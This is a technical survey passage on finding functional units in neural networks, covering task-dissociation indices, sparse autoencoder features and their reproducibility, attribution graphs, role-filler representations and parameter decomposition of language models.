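The intended drops average 0.364 and 0.314 and the side effects 0.036 and 0.026, which gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Saha and colleagues write that the index approaches 1 for a perfect dissociation, but guessing between two answers is right half the time, so even removals that each reduced only their intended task to guessing would score about 0.37 here. The separation is therefore stronger than it looks from 0.278 alone, and comparing the index directly with scores from tasks that are harder to guess would be misleading.

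In these networks, only the general linear maps found a separation. Reordering and rotation both scored near zero at every subspace size, from two to 50 dimensions. Saha and colleagues also tried an older method that finds the single direction that best predicts the motion or the colour. The predictions accounted for more than three quarters of the variation, but removing the directions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. As with probes, researchers may be able to read out information that the network doesn't depend on.

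### Anti and DM1 in softplus and tanh networks

For their main comparison, Saha and colleagues trained networks on 11 of the tasks from the 2019 experiment and tried to separate Anti from DM1, which share no processing steps. The networks got more than 95 per cent of answers right on every task with either activation function.

| Division | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, sorted by their variance in the two tasks | 0.59 | 0.00 |
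| Best reassignment of neurons | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74 per cent of the neurons were specialised for one of the two tasks, and the separation was already visible in individual neurons. In the tanh networks, 30 per cent seemed to be specialised, but silencing them impaired the other task as much as the one they seemed specialised for. Rotation and general linear maps still revealed clear double dissociations. This is good evidence for Driscoll and colleagues' claim, at least for this pair of tasks.

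The softplus score falls slightly from rotations to general linear maps, even though general linear maps include every rotation. The search therefore does not always find the best map, so a low score could also result from a poor search.

### What the controls rule out

The method receives the names of the two tasks and their correct answers, so it might create the separation it finds. Saha and colleagues tested this in the ten motion-and-colour networks. For each learned map, they tried 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts in different directions. They also trained new maps on shuffled answers. The average index was 0.261 for the learned maps, compared with 0.0009 for the random maps and 0.010 for the maps trained on shuffled answers.

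These controls show that a flexible map is not enough to produce a double dissociation. Random maps are the weaker control, because a small random subspace in a space of 256 dimensions will miss almost any particular structure. Shuffling is a better test, because the search has the same freedom to fit the answers but no real relation to find. Neither control shows that only the learned subspaces would work, and neither was part of the tests on Anti and DM1.

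The method has one advantage over distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation directly on the results of interventions. Saha and colleagues train the map on what a readout can recover from each block, then test it with ablation. This test is mostly independent of the training, but the way they chose between versions of the map keeps it from being entirely independent.

Further evidence comes from pairs of tasks that share computation. DlyDM1 is DM1 with a delay between the two stimuli, so it also requires memory. CtxDM1 adds a second type of stimulus that the network has to ignore. For each pair, Saha and colleagues report the highest index from any general linear map they tried:

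| Pair of tasks | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Anti and DM1 | 0.704 | 0.472 |
| DM1 and DlyDM1 | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| DM1 and CtxDM1 | 0.048 | 0.002 |

The method did not falsely identify separate parts for tasks that overlap, which counts in its favour. But Saha and colleagues go too far in calling these pairs nonmodular. Suppose a network has one part that compares stimuli and another that remembers them. Removing the memory part would harm only DlyDM1, and removing the comparison part would harm both tasks. No removal would harm DM1 alone, so the index would be zero even though the network had two distinct parts.

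For tasks like these, the useful units are the shared steps, as in the 2019 clusters and Driscoll and colleagues' motifs. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) likewise found that networks making economic choices used largely overlapping subspaces for four of five tasks. In the fifth task, the options appeared one after the other and the network had to remember them. It used a subspace nearly at right angles to the rest. The residual in the motion-and-colour networks may also contain shared steps, since removing it lowered performance on both tasks by about 15 percentage points.

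The index also covers only two tasks at a time. A subspace that matters for Anti but not for DM1 may also be necessary for several of the other nine tasks. Calling it "the Anti subspace" would then be as misleading as calling a transistor "the Donkey Kong transistor".

### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues then applied the three levels to existing image and language models. These models have no pair of tasks to separate, so the training used examples that match in one respect and differ in another. For images, they redrew 800 photographs in 800 artistic styles. They trained the map to place versions of the same photograph close together in a content subspace, and different photographs in the same style close together in a style subspace.

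They tested the subspaces by retrieval on new images. For each image, they found its 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted how many had the same style or content. The style ratio is the share of neighbours with the same style in the style subspace, divided by the share in the content subspace. The content ratio is the reverse, and a ratio of 1 means no separation. These are the results for Swin-Base, a transformer for images:

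| Division | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| General linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most other image models gave similar results, but for the ResNets, an older family, neither ratio rose above 1.3 even with a general linear map. With shuffled labels, the ratios for Swin-Base stayed close to 1. The method also correctly failed to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's identity, because the content determines the identity.

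For language models, the two properties were meaning and grammatical structure. "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" has the same structure as "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting", but a different meaning. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the structure subspace was better than the meaning subspace at finding sentences with the same structure. Its relative advantage was 94 per cent with a general linear map, 85 per cent with a rotation and 33 per cent with reordered neurons. The meaning subspace had a smaller advantage at finding paraphrases, about 66 per cent with either the general linear map or the rotation. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that some of this smaller advantage may come from shared words.

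Saha and colleagues describe both results in their abstract as dissociations under ablation, but the experiments on images and sentences measured retrieval. Retrieval shows that a linear map can separate two kinds of information, but not that the model uses them separately. The single directions for motion and colour also carried information, and removing it hardly mattered. The retrieval test also rewards nearly the same thing as the training did. They propose the missing test themselves, which is to remove the content subspace and see whether the model loses its ability to recognise objects while it can still judge textures.

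Brain scans provide some independent support, since the training used no brain data. The style subspace better predicted activity in the early visual areas of people looking at photographs, while the content subspace better predicted activity in later areas that respond to objects. In the brain's language areas, however, the model's full activations predicted activity better than either subspace did.

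### Divisions that do not start from a pair of tasks

This method requires knowing what tasks the network performs. One alternative is to start from the network's connections, as people do when they group the functions of a compiled program into modules. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) applies Simon's idea of near decomposability to weights, dividing networks into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups.

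The n-cut measures how cleanly a network divides into groups of neurons, with lower values meaning cleaner divisions. Each group has a score equal to the total strength of the connections leaving it divided by the total strength of all connections at its neurons, counting those inside the group twice. The n-cut is the sum of these scores. For example, two triangles joined by a single connection have an n-cut of 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29. Filan found that trained networks usually divided more cleanly than networks with random weights. They often also divided more cleanly than networks with the same weights in shuffled positions, so the arrangement of the weights mattered as well as their sizes.

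A cleanly wired group may not have a distinct job, so Filan also compared the groups with random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer. He tested how much performance dropped when he silenced a group and whether its neurons responded to similar features of the input. Only some groups passed. In an image network he used as an illustration, neurons grouped by their activity responded more consistently to similar features than neurons grouped by their weights.

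Clustering doesn't require a list of tasks, but it assigns whole neurons to groups, so it would probably have missed the separation in the tanh networks, where the same neurons served both tasks. Saha and colleagues can find parts that don't line up with individual neurons, but only for functions they have already named.

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, ask whether a given network can be divided at all, and propose a formal test for networks that sort inputs into classes. A decomposition consists of several smaller components, each of which scores one class or group of classes, and a rule that combines their scores. It has to meet two conditions:

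- **Agreement near the boundary.** For inputs within a distance τ of the decision boundary, where a tiny change can alter the network's answer, the combined components may disagree with the original network on at most a small share ε.
- **Distinct parts.** The overlap between any two components must stay below a limit γ, and each component must be smaller than the original by a set margin.

The first condition is stricter than equal accuracy. Suppose a network sorts whole numbers by whether they are at least 50, and its replacement uses 52 instead. The two networks agree on 98 of the numbers from 1 to 100, but on only eight of the ten from 45 to 54. Without the second condition, several complete copies of the network would pass.

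Checking every input near the boundary is impossible, so Lee and colleagues search for disagreements among inputs where the network's answer is close to changing. They build the components by pruning the original network. Language transformers mostly passed the test, but vision models often failed. Lee and colleagues suggest that many visual tasks are inherently hard to decompose.

This does not contradict the separation of content and style, because a vision model may keep those apart and still use the same parts to recognise cats and dogs. A failed test is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because it shows only that the components the search found were not good enough. A different division of the network, perhaps along directions that pruning can't isolate, might still meet both conditions.

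## Sparse features as the units of a language model

To look for the parts of a network responsible for named tasks, or for the variables of a written algorithm, researchers must first list those tasks or variables, and a language model represents far more than anyone could list. Researchers therefore often start from the activations and look for a large set of directions, only a few of which are needed at a time to describe what the model computes on any text. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network trained on the activations of the larger one.

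### How a sparse autoencoder works

The aim is to undo superposition, which packs many features into fewer neurons. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the language model on a large collection of text and record the activations x at one location, such as the residual stream after a certain layer.
2. Encode x as a much longer list of numbers, f. Researchers call the entries of this list latents.
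3. Keep only a few latents active and set the rest to zero.
4. Reconstruct x from the active latents. Each latent has its own direction in activation space, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the latent's value.
5. Compare x̂ with x and adjust the autoencoder's weights slightly to reduce the loss. The language model's own weights stay the same.

In symbols, the standard version is

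f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the latents)

The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second part penalises active latents, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error.

The earlier example of three features in two neurons shows what the penalty does. The features' directions are 120 degrees apart, and the second is (−0.5, 0.87). If only this feature is present, at strength 2, the activations are (−1, 1.73). An autoencoder whose latents have the three feature directions computes −1, 2 and −1, which ReLU turns into 0, 2 and 0. The reconstruction is exact, and the penalty is 2λ. An autoencoder whose latents point left, right, up and down can also reconstruct the activations exactly, but its "left" latent must be 1 and its "up" latent 1.73, so the penalty is 2.73λ. Training therefore favours the feature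 directions, even though the autoencoder isn't given them.

An autoencoder could lower the sparsity penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking its latents and lengthening their directions, so developers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Some newer versions replace the penalty with a rule for which latents to keep. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each input, BatchTopK applies a similar limit to a whole batch, and JumpReLU sets a latent to zero if it is below its learned threshold.

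### Labels without a hypothesis

This method is attractive because it requires no hypothesis about what the model does. Researchers label each latent afterwards by reading the texts that activate it. In 2023, Anthropic reported decomposing a 512-neuron layer of a small transformer into more than 4,000 latents, which many researchers call features. Separate features responded to DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. Single neurons were much harder to label. For example, one neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

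A human evaluator found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons, without knowing which were which. Descriptions written by a language model also predicted the activity of features better than that of neurons. Artificially activating a feature changed the model's output in predictable ways. The researchers also found largely the same features in different models.

Anthropic described the number of features as a "knob" that sets the resolution. Using fewer features gives a coarse view that is easier to understand, while using more reveals subtler properties. Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the model's true features. But if every setting gives a different, equally good list, there are no grounds for calling any of them the model's own division into parts.

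### Small autoencoders miss features and large ones combine them

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of units, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided further). They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The smallest had 768 latents and the largest had 98,304. In most of the autoencoders, about 40 latents were active at a time.

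One test for completeness "stitched" autoencoders together by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one. If an added latent lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller autoencoder missed. If it raises the error, the smaller autoencoder already had that information and now counts it twice. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so the test sorted the latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller autoencoder generally lowered the error.

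Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 fell below this threshold. Adding these 657 to the smallest autoencoder reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smallest autoencoder had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On texts where this latent was active, the smallest autoencoder's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the second-smallest's was 0.29 higher. Error fell with every increase in size, from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, so there was no sign that even the largest autoencoder's set of features was complete.

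The remaining latents in the larger autoencoders overlapped with those in the smaller ones. Some showed feature splitting, in which one broad latent becomes several narrower ones. In earlier research, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, had split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. Other latents each resembled several latents in the smaller autoencoder.

Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. An autoencoder with nine latents can have one for each combination and use only the "blue square" latent. The penalty favours the second description because it is sparser, but that description doesn't show that colour and shape are separate variables.

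To find out whether real latents were combinations of this kind, they trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one's latents. It described each of the 49,152 latents using about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein divided into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that begin with a capital E. One for the Android operating system divided into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

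They tested these divisions by giving a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size, and using those latents in place of the meta-latents made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

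This is good evidence that many latents are not atomic, but much weaker evidence that the meta-latents are the true parts. The meta-latents account for only 55 per cent of the variation in the latents' directions, and someone had to choose how many there would be, too. Leask and colleagues say their methods do not identify canonical units and that they do not know whether such units exist.

Dividing features more finely can also make their labels less reliable. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether a latent activates on all the texts that fit its label. They had a language model write ten texts similar to examples that activated the latent, then counted how many of the new texts also activated it. In an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents they tested had clear labels. Of these,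 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on no more than a fifth. Human judges found 79 per cent of the texts that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83 per cent of the texts that did activate it.

Wider autoencoders had lower sensitivity on average. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a latent for mathematics does not activate on a text about algebra because a narrower latent for algebra activates instead. The sensitivity figures may be too high, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare latents and those that did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples. In the widest autoencoders, this excluded 79 per cent of latents.

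### Training again from a different random start

A list of a model's true features should not depend on the random initial weights of the autoencoder used to find them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which determines those weights. With 131,000 latents on one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. They found the same problem in three language models and with several kinds of autoencoder. The standard kind, which uses ReLU and a sparsity penalty, was more stable than TopK.

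Leask and colleagues, by contrast, report that 94 per cent of latents had a match in another autoencoder of the same size. The two results are not directly comparable, because Leask's team studied a smaller model with the more stable kind of autoencoder and let several latents match the same one if their directions were similar. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose's approach, describes a stricter count. It pairs latents one to one and counts a pair as shared only if the same two latents match in both their encoder and decoder weights, with similarities above 0.7.

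The latents that change between seeds also matter less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in another training run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the model's output. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording.

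Together, the unstable latents covered subspaces that reappeared across runs, so they were not just noise. But each run divided these subspaces differently. Suppose the model uses a plane in which no direction is special. One run may put three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300. No latent in the first run has a close match in the second, although both sets describe the same plane. The rotated network in the first section had the same ambiguity. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed in an artificial model with known features that an autoencoder can recover such a subspace without recovering the same individual latents each time. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also cites evidence that the spaces spanned by the features are similar even across different language models. The subspace is therefore a better candidate for a reproducible unit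 than the individual latent, at least for this part of the activations.

### Comparison with random directions

Agreement between seeds shows only that training gives consistent results. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the results are correct. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. They gave each autoencoder the right number of latents and level of sparsity.

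Four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and almost all of those were common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent, and 99.9 per cent when all the features were equally common, although it had been the less stable kind in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well even when most of its features are wrong. The features in this test were unrealistically independent of each other, but Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to make recovery harder.

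Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so they compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones. The main tests used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and 73,728 latents, and there were three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent's direction is random and stays fixed. Training can change only when the latent is active.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine which inputs activate a latent are random and stay fixed. Training can change the threshold and the latent's direction.
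- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting position must stay at 0.8 or more.

They used four standard measures. The first was the share of variation that the autoencoder reproduced. For the second, a language model described each latent, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. The third measured how well single latents could predict a property such as the sentiment of a review. The fourth was an editing test. After a swap of latents between "Paris" and "Tokyo", for instance, the model should say that Paris is in Japan but still say that its people speak French. Korznikov and colleagues summarise the results as follows:

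| Measure | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Prediction from single latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

On this evidence, a high score on these measures does not show that an autoencoder has found the model's features. With tens of thousands of latents, some will track almost any property by chance. Probe results can mislead in a similar way, as when a probe found sentiment in an untrained BERT.

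The claim that random baselines match trained autoencoders is too strong for the strictest baselines. With a fully frozen decoder, the autoencoder reproduced only 58% of the variation and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing. The best baseline results came from the soft-frozen decoder, which is far from random. Its directions must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points, which lets them turn by up to 37 degrees. A latent that starts at right angles to a true feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, far more than chance would produce in a space of 2,304 dimensions. So the soft-frozen autoencoder may have learned a good deal about the real features while staying near its starting point. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves.

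### Choosing features for a purpose

The usual defence of sparse autoencoders is that one way of dividing up activation space can be useful without being the only one. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes of autoencoder and choosing one to suit the task. In their tests, the best size for predicting a property from a single latent varied between datasets. This defence is close to the explanatory pluralism that Williams and colleagues favour.

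A purpose also makes it possible to say what would count as a good set of features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, take the purpose to be explaining a model's behaviour in terms that people understand. They derive five requirements from it:

- No two features represent the same concept.
- The features together cover all the relevant concepts.
- Each feature represents only one concept.
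- No feature is permanently inactive.
- Only a few features are active on any input, because nobody can use an explanation with a thousand terms.

These requirements depend on how detailed the list of concepts is. "Mathematics" and "algebra" can each be the right unit for a different question, so meeting the requirements does not take a canonical set of units.

Zhang and Wang then examined hundreds of autoencoders and found that a few latents account for a disproportionate share of the activity. The ten most frequently active latents typically contributed 7.8 per cent of the total on each input, and more than 30 per cent in some autoencoders. The latents that contributed most were harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate each other. An average interpretability score gives every latent the same weight, so it can be high even if the explanations people read are full of poorly understood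 features.

The defence therefore holds only if someone tests the features on the intended task. A latent for harmful requests that activates on only half of them may be good enough for finding examples to study, but it would be a poor alarm because it would miss the other half, even if its label accurately describes the texts that activate it.

### From features to larger nodes

Even good features are small units, so to explain how a model arrives at an answer, researchers have to show how features affect each other and which of them work together. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, does this with a "replacement model", in which transcoders replace the language model's MLPs. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations.

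The researchers then draw an attribution graph for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, and error terms for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. The connections show how strongly each node contributes to others and finally to the next token. Such graphs are too large to read directly, so analysts look at what activates each feature and what it affects, then group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes".

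*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper, gives a well-known example. The researchers asked one of Anthropic's Claude models for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Several features in the graph responded to different aspects of Texas, and the researchers grouped them into a single Texas node. The Dallas features contributed to this node. The Texas node and a group of features that promoted the names of capitals then contributed to the answer. According to the graph, the model first works out the state and then its capital, even though the prompt never mentions Texas.

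The researchers tested this by intervening in the original model. If the Texas node holds the state, replacing it with the corresponding features for California should change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did. The test resembles the interchange interventions on Alpaca, except that the hypothesis came from the graph. Intervening in the original model matters because the graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently.

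The result is evidence that a unit represents the state, but it is weaker evidence about exactly which features belong to that unit. The answer might have been the same if the analysts had left out one Texas feature or included another. A group may also be more stable than its members, because if a larger set of features splits one Texas feature into three, an analyst can put all three into the same node.

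Grouping features by hand is slow. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* gives a language model descriptions of the features and asks it to form the groups. For 97 of 100 questions about capitals that required an intermediate step, it produced a group for that step. Its groups were as easy to interpret as those people made. This tests whether the groups make sense to a reader, and finding out whether the model being studied uses them still requires intervention.

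*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* points out that attribution graphs can contain thousands of nodes even for short prompts, and that researchers often do not validate feature labels by intervention. It proposes fixed rules that group features by how they respond to a small set of prompts about the relevant concepts. These rules are easier to check than an analyst's judgment, but someone still has to choose the concepts.

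### Units made of content and role

Sparse autoencoders treat activations as sums of separate features. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves out how the parts of a sentence fit together. If a model simply added vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same activations. A model could have separate features for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but it would then need one for every combination of word and position.

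They propose that a unit combines a content vector, which they call a filler, with a vector for its role. The combination is a tensor product, a table containing every number in the first vector multiplied by every number in the second. Let "cats" be (1, 2), "dogs" (3, 1), subject (1, 1) and object (1, −1). The tables for "cats chase dogs", leaving out the verb, are

| | First column | Second column |
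|---|---|---|
| Cats as subject | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Dogs as object | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| Sum | (4, 3) | (−2, 1) |

For "dogs chase cats", the second column of the sum is (2, −1) instead, so the two sentences differ. One can also recover the words. Adding the columns of the first sum and halving the result gives (1, 2), so the subject is "cats". Subtracting the second column from the first and halving gives (3, 1), so the object is "dogs". The full formula for a set of activations is

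W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where f stands for fillers, r for roles and ⊗ for the tensor product. The weights W and the constant b allow for stretching, rotating and shifting the space, so the structure need not be visible in individual neurons.

To test whether a network has such units, McCoy and colleagues choose a set of roles and fit the vectors, W, and b to the network's activations. They then replace the activations with the formula's results and check whether the network still gives the right answer. They tested GPT-OSS-20b, an openly released OpenAI model, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short computer programs and three kinds of grammatical change, replacing its activations for the variable parts of the input in all 25 layers. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own when the roles were designed for each task.

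The causal test changes only part of the activations. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the one for "polite" describing the subject. The model should then respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving adjectives this way worked 98 per cent of the time in a task of changing sentences to the present tense. In arithmetic, they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Such edits worked 97.8 per cent of the time. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent.

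Most of these edits changed the activations of several tokens, because each token's activations also carry information about earlier tokens. When the researchers edited only the activations of the target word, changes of content still worked almost as well, but changes of role worked much less often. The model apparently stores a word's identity mainly at that word's position and the sentence's structure across several positions.

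The edits alone do not show that content and role are separate parts, since the formula could have assigned a separate vector to each pair. McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted it again without certain pairs. With small networks that process lists of letters, for example, they left out every list with C in third place, then tested the formula on such lists. If content and role did not combine systematically, the best strategy for n unfamiliar pairs would be to guess their order, with a 1 in n! chance of being right, or one in six for three pairs. The formula did clearly better than this for almost all the networks. In GPT-OSS, it succeeded with several unfamiliar pairs on every task except arithmetic.

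This is stronger evidence about the form of the units than a list of labelled latents, because it predicts the activations for combinations not used in the fitting. It does not rule out sparse features, and McCoy and colleagues allow that a network may use both. They also note that several other ways of combining content and role would pass the same tests, and that they have not explained how the network produces these combinations.

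The method also lacks the main advantage of sparse autoencoders, because the researcher must supply a hypothesis about the roles, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. For networks that reversed lists of letters, roles based on position from both ends gave an almost perfect approximation, while roles based only on position from the left gave a poor one. A researcher who had tried only the second set could easily have concluded that the networks did not combine content with position.

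## Dividing a language model's weights into components

Some researchers divide a language model's weights into components to find out which weights perform a given calculation. Sparse features and McCoy and colleagues' pairs of content and role don't identify these weights, because they describe the model's activations, which are the results of its calculations. For example, a list of features may show that a model represents Texas at one layer and Austin at a later one, but not which weights turn one into the other. Transcoders don't show this either, because they replace an MLP's weights with their own. Someone who wants to change the model by editing its weights therefore still doesn't know which ones to edit.

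A network's weights can be written as one long list of numbers. A parameter component is another list of the same length, and the network's components add up to the original list. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may be scattered over several layers, but a single component can contain them all. Setting this component to zero should not change the network's output on inputs unrelated to the sky.

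There are infinitely many ways to split a network's weights into a sum of components, so Braun and colleagues set three criteria. The components must add up to the network's weights (faithfulness). As few of them as possible should be needed for any one input (minimality), and each should involve as little machinery as possible (simplicity). The criteria come from the principle of minimum description length, which holds that the shortest description of data is the best. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate, but it is longer than necessary if the network's real parts span many neurons.

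The rotated network from the first section shows how minimality can favour one division over another. The layer after the rotation recovers the two digits with these weights:

| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Tens digit | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Units digit | 0.71 | 0.71 |

We can split this table into rows, one component per digit, or into columns, one per neuron. For the number 4, the activations are (2.83, 2.83). The tens-digit row contributes 0.71 × 2.83 − 0.71 × 2.83 = 0, so we can remove it. The two columns contribute (2, 2) and (−2, 2), which add up to the correct digits (0, 4), so we need both. Among the numbers from 1 to 99, one row is enough for the 18 that have a single digit or end in zero, and one column is enough for the nine with two equal digits.

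### From copies of the network to rank-one pieces

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in January 2025. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then adds up only the k components with the highest estimates and runs the network with the resulting weights. Training adjusts the components until this reduced network gives the original network's output, while other terms in the loss keep the components simple and their sum close to the original weights.

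The researchers tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One compressed many input features into a smaller number of neurons and then reconstructed them, and the method found one component for each feature. Another computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and a third spread such functions across multiple layers. In the last two networks, the components matched the individual functions, with small errors.

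The method was impractical for larger networks. Every component was as big as the whole network, so 10,000 components of a model with 67 million weights would contain 670 billion numbers. The researcher also had to guess k in advance, and gradients often predict poorly the effect of removing a component.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced the full-sized components with much smaller pieces. Each piece belongs to one table of weights and has rank one, so two lists of numbers determine it completely. V is the direction the piece reads from the incoming activations, and U is the direction it writes to. The tens-digit row above is such a piece, which reads along (0.71, −0.71) and writes along (1, 0). In a 768 by 768 table, a piece takes 1,536 numbers to specify instead of 589,824. A table can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which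 allows for superposition.

The stochastic method also needs neither k nor the gradient estimates. It trains a function to predict how important each piece is on each input, and checks the predictions by weakening the pieces predicted to be unimportant by random amounts. It recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks from January and in two harder ones where the earlier method had failed.

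Christensen and Smith (2025) extended the method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They trained a tiny transformer with two attention heads on sequences in which a special token occurs twice, the second time at the end. The model had to repeat the token that followed the first occurrence. To do this, it must first store, at the position after the first special token, information about which token came before. At the final position, it must then use that information to find the right token and copy it. The method recovered both steps. Five of the six weight matrices used one component each, and the sixth, which had to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens, used 11.

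Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active pieces. Suppressing the directions of one or two of these pieces in the original model made it much less likely to predict the right sport for one athlete and hardly affected its prediction for the other. With so few examples, training could create new calculations in unused pieces instead of finding the ones the model already performs. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the layers at a time.

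### The search for damaging removals

The current version is adversarial parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Half of the team works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The researchers had found that random removals gave too favourable a picture, because a decomposition could survive nearly all of them and still fail badly on a few. Their method therefore looks for the worst ones. Each training step works as follows:

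1. For each token in a text, a separate network estimates the causal importance g of every piece, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary).
2. The method multiplies each piece by a number m = g + (1 − g)r, where r lies between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1.
3. A search procedure, the adversary, adjusts the values of r to make the model's output as different as possible from the original.
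4. Training changes the pieces and the importance estimates to reduce the loss.

The loss has five terms. The first two use the KL divergence to measure the change in output. The KL divergence is zero if two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when the adversary picks r |
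| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when r is random |
| Importance minimality | High importance values, through the sum of g^p, with p falling from 2 to 0.4 during training |
| Frequency minimality | Pieces that are important on many tokens |
| Weight difference | The squared gap between the sum of the pieces and the original weights |

The frequency term discourages pieces that do two unrelated jobs. It multiplies each piece's total importance, s, by log₂(1 + s). Suppose one piece is necessary on four tokens of a text, two for each job. Its penalty is 4 × log₂5 ≈ 9.3. If two separate pieces did those jobs, each necessary on two tokens, their combined penalty would be 2 × 2 × log₂3 ≈ 6.3. The importance term alone would be the same in both cases, so it would not favor splitting the piece.

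Removing all the supposedly unimportant pieces together and checking that the output stays the same is too weak a test, because two pieces can cancel each other. Suppose piece A adds 5 to the score of some word, piece B subtracts 5, and the rest of the model gives the word a score of 2. Removing both pieces leaves the score at 2, but removing only A lowers it to −3.

| Piece A | Piece B | Score of the word |
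|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 2 |
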